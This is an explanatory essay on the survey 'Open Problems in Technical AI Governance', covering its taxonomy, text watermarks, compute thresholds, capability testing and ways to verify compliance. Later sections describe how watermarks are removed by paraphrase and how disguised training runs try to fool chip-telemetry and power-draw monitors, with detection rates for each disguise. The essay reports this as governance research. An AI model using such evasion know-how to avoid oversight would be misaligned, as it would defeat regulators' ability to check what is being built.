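# "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" by Reuel, Bucknall and co-authors: its taxonomy, its problems and its reception

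## What is the paper, and how does it divide the field?

AI governance consists of the rules, norms and institutions through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence and hold its makers to account. Much of it depends on technical groundwork. If a law obliges companies to test their AI systems for dangerous abilities, the law can only work as well as the tests do, and an international limit on very large AI projects would achieve little if nobody could detect such projects. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, surveys the places where that groundwork is missing. It names and defines the field of technical AI governance, sorts its problems into a grid, and lists 101 example questions for researchers.

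Anka Reuel of Stanford University and Ben Bucknall of the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work as equal contributors, listed in random order. They posted it online in July 2024. The revised version, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in April 2025. It has 33 authors from universities, think tanks and a few AI organizations such as Hugging Face, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to a note beneath the abstract, only the two leads endorse every part of the paper.

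The intended readers are technical researchers who want their work to be useful for policy, and the people who fund them. A guide near the start matches problems to researchers' backgrounds, listing, for instance, seventeen areas for cryptographers and four for mathematicians and statisticians. An appendix contains a two-page brief for policymakers, which recommends among other things that government AI safety institutes, which mostly test models, also do their own research on these topics. There is also an online repository of the open questions. A summary of the paper by co-author Lisa Soder's think tank, interface, also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, directs readers to it.

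An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model does well on examples from a body of data. Compute means both the specialized chips that do this work and the amount of arithmetic they perform. After training, developers or outsiders can run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. A company that offers a model to the public usually adds other software, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The model and this software together form an AI system, and putting the system into use is called deployment.

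### The definition and its borders

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". They describe three uses for it, which they label identifying, informing and enhancing.

Technical work can identify where governments need to step in. Someone who follows progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes, meaning realistic fake footage of real people, and can argue for a response before the harm is widespread. Technical work can also inform the choice between options. A regulator might have to choose between requiring developers to register their models and requiring them to disclose information about them, or between setting rules in advance and judging cases afterwards. Which works better may depend on technical details, and a better understanding of how AI causes harm would help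 the regulator decide. Finally, technical work can enhance the options with new ways to enforce a rule or comply with it. For example, outside auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't look inside. Test methods that work under that restriction would make audits more thorough, and so make safety requirements easier to enforce.

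"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" excludes AI safety research, which tries to make the systems themselves safer, and other work that directly improves a system's performance or robustness, except where such work supports governance. This exception brings in some work that most people would call safety research, such as methods to stop users from retraining a model for harmful purposes when its developer has released the weights for anyone to download. The survey includes these methods because they would make open release less risky and so widen the choices available. The authors concede that their material on security is close to AI safety and that many of its topics could fit under either heading. In practice, whether work is in scope seems to depend on its purpose, so the same technique can be included in one case and excluded in another.

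The other neighboring field is sociotechnical research, which studies a technology and the society around it as a single system. Reuel and colleagues focus more narrowly on technical work as a governance tool, and regard the two approaches as complementary. In a preview talk, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2024) put the relation more strongly, saying he views technical AI governance as "strictly in service of" sociotechnical, political and other solutions.

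The authors leave out the use of AI by governments and the use of AI to defend against harms from AI. They also leave out the internal processes of AI companies because, they say, these mostly raise non-technical problems. They acknowledge that a purely technical list omits effects on labor and relations between states.

### The grid

The taxonomy has two axes, capacities and targets. Capacities are things that governance needs to be able to do, and targets are the parts of an AI system that they apply to. The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Data includes test sets as well as training sets.

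Four of the six capacities apply to each target. Assessment means finding out what a system is like, including its effects on society. Access means giving outsiders what they need to study AI, whether that is a model, a dataset or computing power. Verification means checking a specific claim. In the paper's example, uncovering details about the data behind a model is assessment, while confirming or refuting the claim that developers trained the model on one particular dataset is verification. Security means keeping unauthorized people out of systems and preventing malicious use.

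The remaining two capacities apply to all the targets. Operationalization means translating principles, laws and goals into concrete procedures and technical standards. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking the AI industry as a whole, so that decisions are based on current information. The table gives examples for each pairing, and its last column shows the number of research questions per capacity.

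| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding copyrighted, private or harmful material; tracing a model's behavior back to its data | Working out which chips matter for AI; telling AI training from other computing jobs | Reliable evaluations; evaluations of AI agents | Measuring effects on users and society | 29 |
| Access | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy; keeping test questions out of training data | Computing power for researchers outside industry | Enough access for auditors and researchers | Studying user logs without exposing users | 15 |
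| Verification | Proving which data a model learned from | Confirming where a chip is and what it has run | Confirming a model's claimed properties; proving who trained it | Proving that the model in use is the one that passed an audit; recognizing AI-generated content | 24 |
| Security | Stopping users from extracting training data | Tamper-resistant chips; limits on how buyers use chips | Preventing theft of weights; making a model unlearn something | Detecting attacks on a model; models that resist harmful retraining | 23 |
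| Operationalization | *All targets:* turning goals into rules; correcting models after release | | | | 3 |
| Ecosystem monitoring | *All targets:* clarifying risks; forecasting; environmental costs; supply chains | | | | 7 |

The paper covers 38 problem areas, counted by subsection. For each one, the authors explain why a solution would matter for governance, describe what nobody yet knows how to do, and cite existing attempts. The questions are spread almost evenly across the targets, with 23 each for data, compute, and models and algorithms, and 22 for deployment. But among the capacities, assessment has 29 questions and operationalization only three, although every law must be operationalized before it can bind anyone. One of the three is which properties of a system, if any, indicate risk reliably enough for regulators to use, and it is arguably a bigger question than all those in many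 cells of the table combined.

### One cell worked through: watermarks

The pairing of verification with deployment includes the problem of recognizing AI-generated content, which had become a popular topic among policymakers by 2024. Reuel and colleagues cite documents from the EU, the White House, the G7 leaders and the British government that take up the idea of watermarking. The aim is to let people tell whether a picture or an article came from a machine, so that they can keep trusting what they see and read. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

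There are a few technical ways to identify AI-generated content. One is to leave the content unmarked and train a classifier to detect it afterwards, but such classifiers have sometimes performed poorly when independent researchers tested them, and detection gets harder as generators improve. Another is to attach a signed note to the file recording where it came from, under a standard called C2PA, but anyone can remove the note. A third is to add a watermark, a signal in the content itself that people can't perceive but a program built to look for it can detect.

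For text, the signal has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method used for its Claude models, which is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes one word at a time from a list of likely candidates, and when several would do equally well, it uses a random number to choose. With a watermark, that number comes from a secret key combined with the previous few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced.

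As a simplified example of watermark statistics, suppose a passage has 20 places where two words were equally good, and the key determines which one the model uses. The watermarked model's text matches the key in all 20 places, while text from elsewhere has a one-half probability of matching at each place and so a probability of (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, of matching at all of them. Real schemes are more elaborate, but they also rely on evidence accumulated over many free choices.

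The weaknesses follow from the same mechanism. A short passage has few free choices, and a factual one may have hardly any. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica". Most computer code also leaves little freedom. A paraphrase replaces the model's choices with someone else's, and because the check for each word depends on the words before it, changing a single word can also spoil the check on the next few. Images and audio are easier to watermark, since their values vary continuously and leave more room to hide a signal. Reuel and colleagues also warn that someone might fake a watermark, for instance if two similar models produce marks that nobody can tell apart.

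On this basis they call the requirements for detecting AI-generated media in laws such as the AI Act "currently unrealizable", citing a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues on the impossibility of strong watermarking for generative models. They leave four questions open:

- how to make watermarks withstand deliberate removal
- how to apply watermarking through metadata
- how well detectors can be expected to work as generators improve
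- what a detector should do with a genuine photograph that someone has edited using AI

Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors don't take a position on whether governments should require watermarks. In a later talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall was more openly doubtful. He gave watermarking as his usual example of policy running ahead of technology, and wondered what purpose a watermark on text serves if people can just reword the text.

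The duty still took effect for new systems on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's account of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. Providers who fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to comply. The European Commission announced the final text in June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and the Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the section for providers. OpenAI changed course by signing. Search Engine Journal reported that it had earlier scrapped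 its own plans for watermarking after a company survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users indicated that they would use the product less.

Some critics object that a watermark must make the writing worse because it interferes with word choice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, after discussing it with the major providers. Google DeepMind also compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for its Gemini model with and without the watermark and found no significant difference. This is decent evidence, though it comes from a developer and from someone who helped write the rules.

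By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed nineteen models with text watermarks. In six older ones, the mark may be missing if a user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some others. A positive result suggests that Claude processed the text at some point, perhaps only to translate a person's own writing. A negative result proves very little, because heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can remove the mark, and another company's model would use a different key.

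The 2024 verdict has held up in part. Large developers can mark text at scale, and within about two years of the survey's first version they were doing so under a legal duty. But AI text is still hard to detect when its author wants to hide its origin. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, so the survey's question about deliberate removal is still unanswered for text.

### How the authors built it, and the limits they admit

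The authors began by searching Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository of working papers, for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and for governance or regulation. They found nothing, though this may be due to vocabulary as much as neglect, since the survey cites many relevant works. They then searched for AI governance in general, compared the aims of existing regulation with the state of the technology, and drew up a first list of capacities and problems. A focus group of five experts criticized the list, and the second axis, the targets, came from their feedback. Further interviews and focus groups involved over 30 researchers and practitioners. Whenever the authors added a capacity, they searched the literature on it and asked experts again what was missing.

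Finally, Reuel and colleagues compared their taxonomy with earlier classifications, including Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance and a 2023 taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which sorts risks to society by who is responsible for them. They report that every major challenge with a technical side in those works has a place in their grid. This is a fairly weak test, because categories as broad as "assessment" and "deployment" would cover most things, and the experts who refined the taxonomy included its own authors.

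The authors acknowledge that experts defined the taxonomy, so it reflects their particular experience, and that there is no ground truth to check it against. They also describe the capacities as "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". Workload classification, which means telling from outside signs whether chips are training a model or doing something else, is an example of the overlap. The authors list it under assessment, then return to it as a way to check that researchers use public computing resources as intended and as a way to verify that a large computing job had nothing to do with AI. A different team could probably have divided the field differently without losing anything important.

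A more practical limit is that the capacities can conflict. Broad outside access to a model may weaken its security. Shutting down a flawed model protects the public but stops researchers from repeating experiments that need that exact version. The authors don't expect anyone to adopt all the solutions within a single framework, and they don't claim that every problem has a solution, since many of the tools they describe are "hypothetical and speculative". Some tools could also be misused. For example, hardware that lets a government see who is training the largest models might also let it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

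These worries reflect a more general one about techno-solutionism, the habit of answering social and political questions with technical fixes alone. The authors warn that such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems that need fixing in turn. They write that solving every problem on the list would still not solve AI governance, and that some of the remaining problems need mainly non-technical work, such as how to give the countries that AI affects a proper part in international decisions about it.

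## How should a law decide which AI models to cover?

A law that puts duties on the makers of powerful AI has to define which models count as powerful, so lawmakers need a practical answer to the survey's question about reliable indicators of risk. They have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

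The survey has no chapter on compute thresholds and doesn't propose a threshold of its own. It mentions them occasionally in its material on computing hardware, where Reuel and colleagues raise their doubts in a single paragraph. They point out that smaller models can outperform larger ones if developers target the training well. A modern system also goes through several rounds of data preparation and training, and it is unclear which of them count toward the compute total. It is also unclear how to count when developers use quantization (calculating with less precise numbers) or dropout (switching off random parts of the model during training). A model's abilities can also rise after training. Reuel and colleagues ask whether there are more precise ways to define which systems a law should cover, and they leave the question open.

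### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a rough estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

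By the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. If another model, with 400 billion parameters, wrote 2 trillion of those tokens, that took a further 2 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because writing text takes only two operations per parameter per token. Counting this work brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the trained model over the threshold, although the model itself is the same.

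The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which compute counts, though they are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes. Providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, even if the developer later discards the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of helper models, such as those that grade answers during training, and the training of a "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate. Operations count equally at any precision, so quantization doesn't change how they are counted for legal purposes.

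These rules can greatly change the total in the example. If the developer generated 20 trillion tokens and kept the best 2 trillion, generating them would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the 2 trillion tokens came from a public dataset, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate them and stay at 9 × 10^24. And if the 400-billion-parameter model had also been trained on 15 trillion tokens, that training would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, none of which would count toward the smaller model. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the estimate, more than the 18% that the synthetic data added, so a developer this close to the threshold could conclude in good faith that its model is above or below it.

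Developers can instead calculate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's other examples partly address the point about small models. A language model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22), because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. So a compute threshold can cover a small model whose strength comes from long training, but not one whose strength comes from better data or a better algorithm.

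### The thresholds in law

The table shows the main compute thresholds as of late 2026. The survey used the last one, from President Biden's executive order on AI, as its example. The California entry is based on Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and a bill summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The status of the EU's higher threshold and of the executive order comes from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use.

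| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, set in the guidelines | The model can do a wide range of tasks | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Further duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Signed September 2025 |
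| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked |

The lower EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it but isn't a general-purpose model, because it does one narrow job. The Commission considered 10^22 before settling on this threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

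The AI Act's higher line, 10^25 FLOP, brings duties to assess and reduce risks. These duties apply to a model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute serves as evidence of capability, so passing the line creates a presumption that the model qualifies. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the line or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It can then argue, with benchmark results for example, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

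The threshold itself is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. An internal Commission note from earlier in the year had listed a review of the threshold as a priority and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

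It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower a threshold. The AI Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The threshold should rise as more developers pass it if the purpose is to single out the few most advanced models, but it should fall if the purpose is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The Act's definition supports raising it, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. However, a given ability doesn't become less dangerous when other models overtake it, though defenses may improve in the meantime.

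### Does compute track risk?

Two of the survey's co-authors took opposite sides on this in separate 2024 papers. Sara Hooker, then at the research lab Cohere for AI, argued against compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she calls them shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always bring more risk. She also objects that they ignore how people use a model after training.

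Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, writing with Leonie Koessler, defended the thresholds as a first filter. They argued that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so it should identify models that deserve a closer look but shouldn't determine by itself which safeguards a developer must adopt. Evaluations should inform that decision. The practical case for this is strong, because developers plan and reserve their computing power in advance and can estimate the figure with little effort before training starts. They can't evaluate a model before it exists.

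Both positions accept that compute measures risk badly. The main question seems to be what happens to the models that a compute threshold misses. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has some paperwork and a chance to contest the result, but probably nobody examines a dangerous model below it unless the law has another way to cover it. On paper, the EU can cover such a model by designating it. California's compute definition has no such exception in Orrick's summary, so Hooker's objection is stronger there.

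Fixed numbers also invite companies to design around them. Reuel and colleagues cite an example from export controls on chips. Nvidia's A800 complied with the US limits of October 2022 but could still do complex AI work, and it was a top seller in China until the government tightened the rules a year later. For AI models, Ansari reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching advanced abilities while staying under a compute threshold:

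- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending an unusually large amount of compute when the model runs

Accounting rules can deal with some of this. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, and under the EU guidelines, developers who merge existing models or build on their weights should include the compute that went into those models. Neither rule covers the fourth technique, which adds no training compute.

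### Gains that come after training

AI systems can improve without a better base model. The survey mentioned this problem in half a sentence in 2024, and it has since become probably the most serious objection to any trigger based on training. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements "non-model gains".

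Some of these gains come from extra computation during inference, when a trained model is run. The user can let the model reason for longer or combine many of its answers. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique of this kind that brought Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough extra inference. He offers these figures as an illustration, without measurements, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds.

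Other gains come from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, divides up its work and feeds results back to it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Building a scaffold costs far less than training a frontier model, and the method spreads freely once people know it. A third kind of gain comes from assets that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data. The size of this gain is hard to estimate from outside. But Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would, which is far more than the tenfold difference between the EU and California compute thresholds.

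None of the thresholds that Ansari reviews covers inference compute. It would be hard to add because inference happens after release. A developer can report how much compute went into a model but can't know how much compute each user will choose to run it with, particularly if anyone can download the weights.

Training compute is still relevant. Goemans and colleagues observe that complex scaffolds can bring larger gains when the base model is better, so a rule that covers the strongest base models also covers those that scaffolds can improve most. They want other forms of governance to complement rules about models, not replace them. Such rules bind their employer, which is a reason for some caution, although several of the additions they discuss would bind it too.

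### Testing for abilities directly

If lawmakers are worried about what a model can do, such as help with weapons or carry out cyberattacks, they could set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability above which duties apply. Such a law would depend entirely on its evaluations, and Reuel and colleagues doubt that the existing ones are good enough.

They mainly argue that a behavioral evaluation, which looks only at what a model does in tests, gives a lower bound on its ability. When a model fails a task, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or whether a different test, perhaps with a reworded question, would have brought it out. Testers also can't try every possible input. With the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, there are about 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens, compared with an estimated 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

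For a legal trigger, this means a test can prove that a model is above the threshold but can't prove that it is below. The developer also has an interest in its model being found below the threshold. A company that runs its own tests could stay outside the law by not trying very hard, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from an honest attempt that failed.

The survey also questions the validity of tests. A result may reflect the testing method rather than the model. Researchers could check a test on "model organisms", small models built to have a known property, but this probably wouldn't help with properties that only the most capable models have. A test may also measure the wrong thing. MMLU, a well-known benchmark, uses question answering as a proxy for understanding, and it is unclear how good a proxy that is. Finally, results may not carry over to real use, since many benchmarks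 score a model in isolation on things that are easy to count.

Contaminated test data makes scores too high. Researchers often publish their test questions, and developers collect training data from the web, so a model may have been trained on the answers. When one team wrote a new set of math problems similar in difficulty to the GSM8k test, some models' scores fell sharply. Keeping the questions private helps, as does a proposed protocol called hashmarks, in which the publisher releases the correct answers only in scrambled form. But weak testing makes scores too low, so a regulator can't apply a simple correction to a score.

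More recent results add a further difficulty, because the score depends on how much computation the tester uses. According to Goemans and colleagues, Gemini 3 is the stronger model overall, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook it on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A law with a capability threshold would therefore have to specify how much computation to allow in testing, and probably also which tools the model may use. Developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. Testers may be able to answer that, but the answer goes out of date when inference gets cheaper or someone builds a better scaffold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for systems whose abilities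 depend on prompting, tools and the software around them.

Regulators also lack agreed methods for evaluating models. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that outside evaluators may use inconsistent methods at first. By October 2026 it still hadn't asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before it gained that power (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

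With tens of models approaching the threshold, a unit of that size can't examine each one in depth, let alone every model below it. That is a good reason to follow Heim and Koessler in applying a simple filter first and saving the demanding tests for the models it selects. But filtering doesn't improve the tests themselves, and Reuel and colleagues warn that a licensing system built on today's evaluations could fail to keep unsafe products off the market while giving people a false sense of security.

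### Company size and reach

A law can also cover models based on who makes them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis. In 2025, while both were still bills, New York's RAISE Act also had a dollar threshold and SB 53 didn't, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final version of SB 53 added the $500 million revenue test.

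These laws and bills apply the money test only to companies whose models already meet the compute test, so it exempts small companies but adds no models. Goemans and colleagues discuss a broader idea, entity governance, in which the rules apply to the organization that provides frontier models or systems. This would cover non-model gains better, because a company's duties would extend to the scaffolds it builds and the inference it sells. However, it would do little about an outsider who downloads an open model and improves it.

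A law could also use a model's reach to decide whether to cover it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes a significant effect on the EU market due to a model's reach, which a regulator could measure by counting users. But this would miss a powerful model that its developer uses only internally. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the AI Act may still cover such a model.

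California's legislators acknowledge in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

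## How could anyone check that developers comply?

Once a law defines which models it covers, someone has to check whether developers comply. Reuel and colleagues call this task verification and distinguish it from assessment, which means studying a system to learn what it can do or how it affects people. Verification means trying to confirm or refute a specific claim, for example that a company has trained no model above the legal compute threshold.

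The developer usually holds the evidence and has good reasons not to share it. Rivals could copy its methods, thieves could steal the weights, and the training data may contain personal information. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a protocol for proving which data went into a model, but the developer would have to give the verifier its training data, weights and code. Most newer proposals try to let the verifier check a claim without seeing any of these.

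### Recognizing training from outside signs

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already collect high-level data about their customers' jobs and could use it for workload classification. A provider would record signals such as power and memory use during jobs of known types, fit a classifier to these examples, and apply it to customers' jobs. If a job looked like training, the provider could estimate its compute and report the job if that estimate passed the threshold.

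The survey left open whether this could work reliably, especially against customers who add noise to their chip use or split a job among several accounts. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) gives a fairly encouraging answer. Rahman works in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training and so has an interest in showing that such an agreement can be enforced.

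The two researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. Some jobs trained AI models, some ran finished ones (inference), and others did unrelated work such as physics simulations or cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers read nine built-in counters, including power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings don't reveal the content of the work, but training produces a recognizable pattern in them because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Their classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of half-minute windows as training or not.

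Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and refitting the classifier to catch them. To estimate how well it would detect new disguises, they left out each of 20 families of disguise in turn and tested the classifier on the missing one. It scored 92.2% on average, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises, whose designers could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. This case matters more because frontier training uses very large numbers of chips.

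False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than they appear from these figures. The classifier misclassified about 3% of windows without training as training. In a data center with 100,000 chips doing only permitted work, it would flag roughly 3,000 chips at any given time. A regulator could wait for repeated alarms or demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then miss more real training.

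The results also depend on accurate counter readings. A cloud customer can't alter the counters, but a company that owns its chips controls the software that reads the counters and could send the regulator invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that such a company's chips would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

An inspector could avoid the counters by measuring electricity from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it hadn't seen. It detected three of four ways of disguising training at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It detected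 the fourth, which mixed small weight updates with inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. However, someone has to install the probes and guard them.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach. The monitor learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, so nobody had to anticipate the disguises. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the test used one chip and a small model, and an operator who secretly trained a model during the initial recordings could leave the monitor unable to detect training, without setting off any alarms.

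These experiments suggest that the classification mostly works and that getting trustworthy signals from thousands of chips is harder. The largest machines that Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight chips. Spreading training over many sites could also weaken compute rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its team's papers proposes countering this with chip tracking, whistleblower programs and limits on unregistered hardware.

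### Attestation by the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a chip that runs code and keeps even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the code it is running.

The signature relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine. It then computes a hash of the program and model that the user has loaded, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. The chip signs the hash with its key. A verifier can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program the developer claims to be running. The chip can also sign hashes of inputs and outputs, so the developer can keep the data secret and later prove what it was by showing a file that matches the hash.

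Reuel and colleagues found much of this missing in practice. Nvidia's H100 was the most notable AI chip with a TEE, but it lacked the software for these uses, and its security had received little independent testing. Tests of the older TEEs in ordinary processors had revealed many potential vulnerabilities. Most TEEs for AI chips also couldn't cover a job that ran on several chips.

The last of these gaps apparently remained in April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from that month, describes TEEs as better suited to single-chip checks than to full frontier training runs, though it relies on an earlier report for this point. It adds that Nvidia has indicated support for multi-chip jobs in a future generation. TEEs are closer to practical use for inference. Ansari notes that Google Cloud sells virtual machines with TEEs, although its service for running Gemini doesn't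 offer customers this protection. He thinks providers could adapt what they have if a regulator required attested inference within two or three years.

The chip could also be physically attacked, since it sits in the building of the company it is supposed to check. If the company could extract the secret key, it could forge any statement. Engineers can seal a chip in a casing that shows damage or erases the key when someone breaks it, but AI chips are hard to seal because they give off a lot of heat and need very fast connections to neighboring chips. Reuel and colleagues report little evidence that such casings work in practice.

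Even if the hardware worked perfectly, governments could misuse it for the kind of surveillance that "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" warns about. The paper suggests that a chip could instead produce evidence only for voluntary verification, with no channel for a regulator to watch or control it remotely.

This is a good answer to fears of a hidden off switch or constant spying. The claim that the proof is voluntary is less convincing, because a treaty or an export license would probably require it, and a company that refused would lose its chips or come under suspicion. The owner would at least know what it was disclosing and to whom. Continuous monitoring of power use doesn't collect anyone's data, but it is harder to defend this way because it only works if the owner can't turn it off.

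### Re-running the training record

A developer could also keep a record of its training and let someone else check it. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, sets out such a scheme for rules on large training runs:

1. Software on each chip occasionally stores a hash of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and snapshots of the weights along the way.
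3. Inspectors collect the hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for them.
4. A neutral cluster of computers, which both sides trust and which has no outside connection, re-runs parts of the transcript to check that they lead to the recorded weights.

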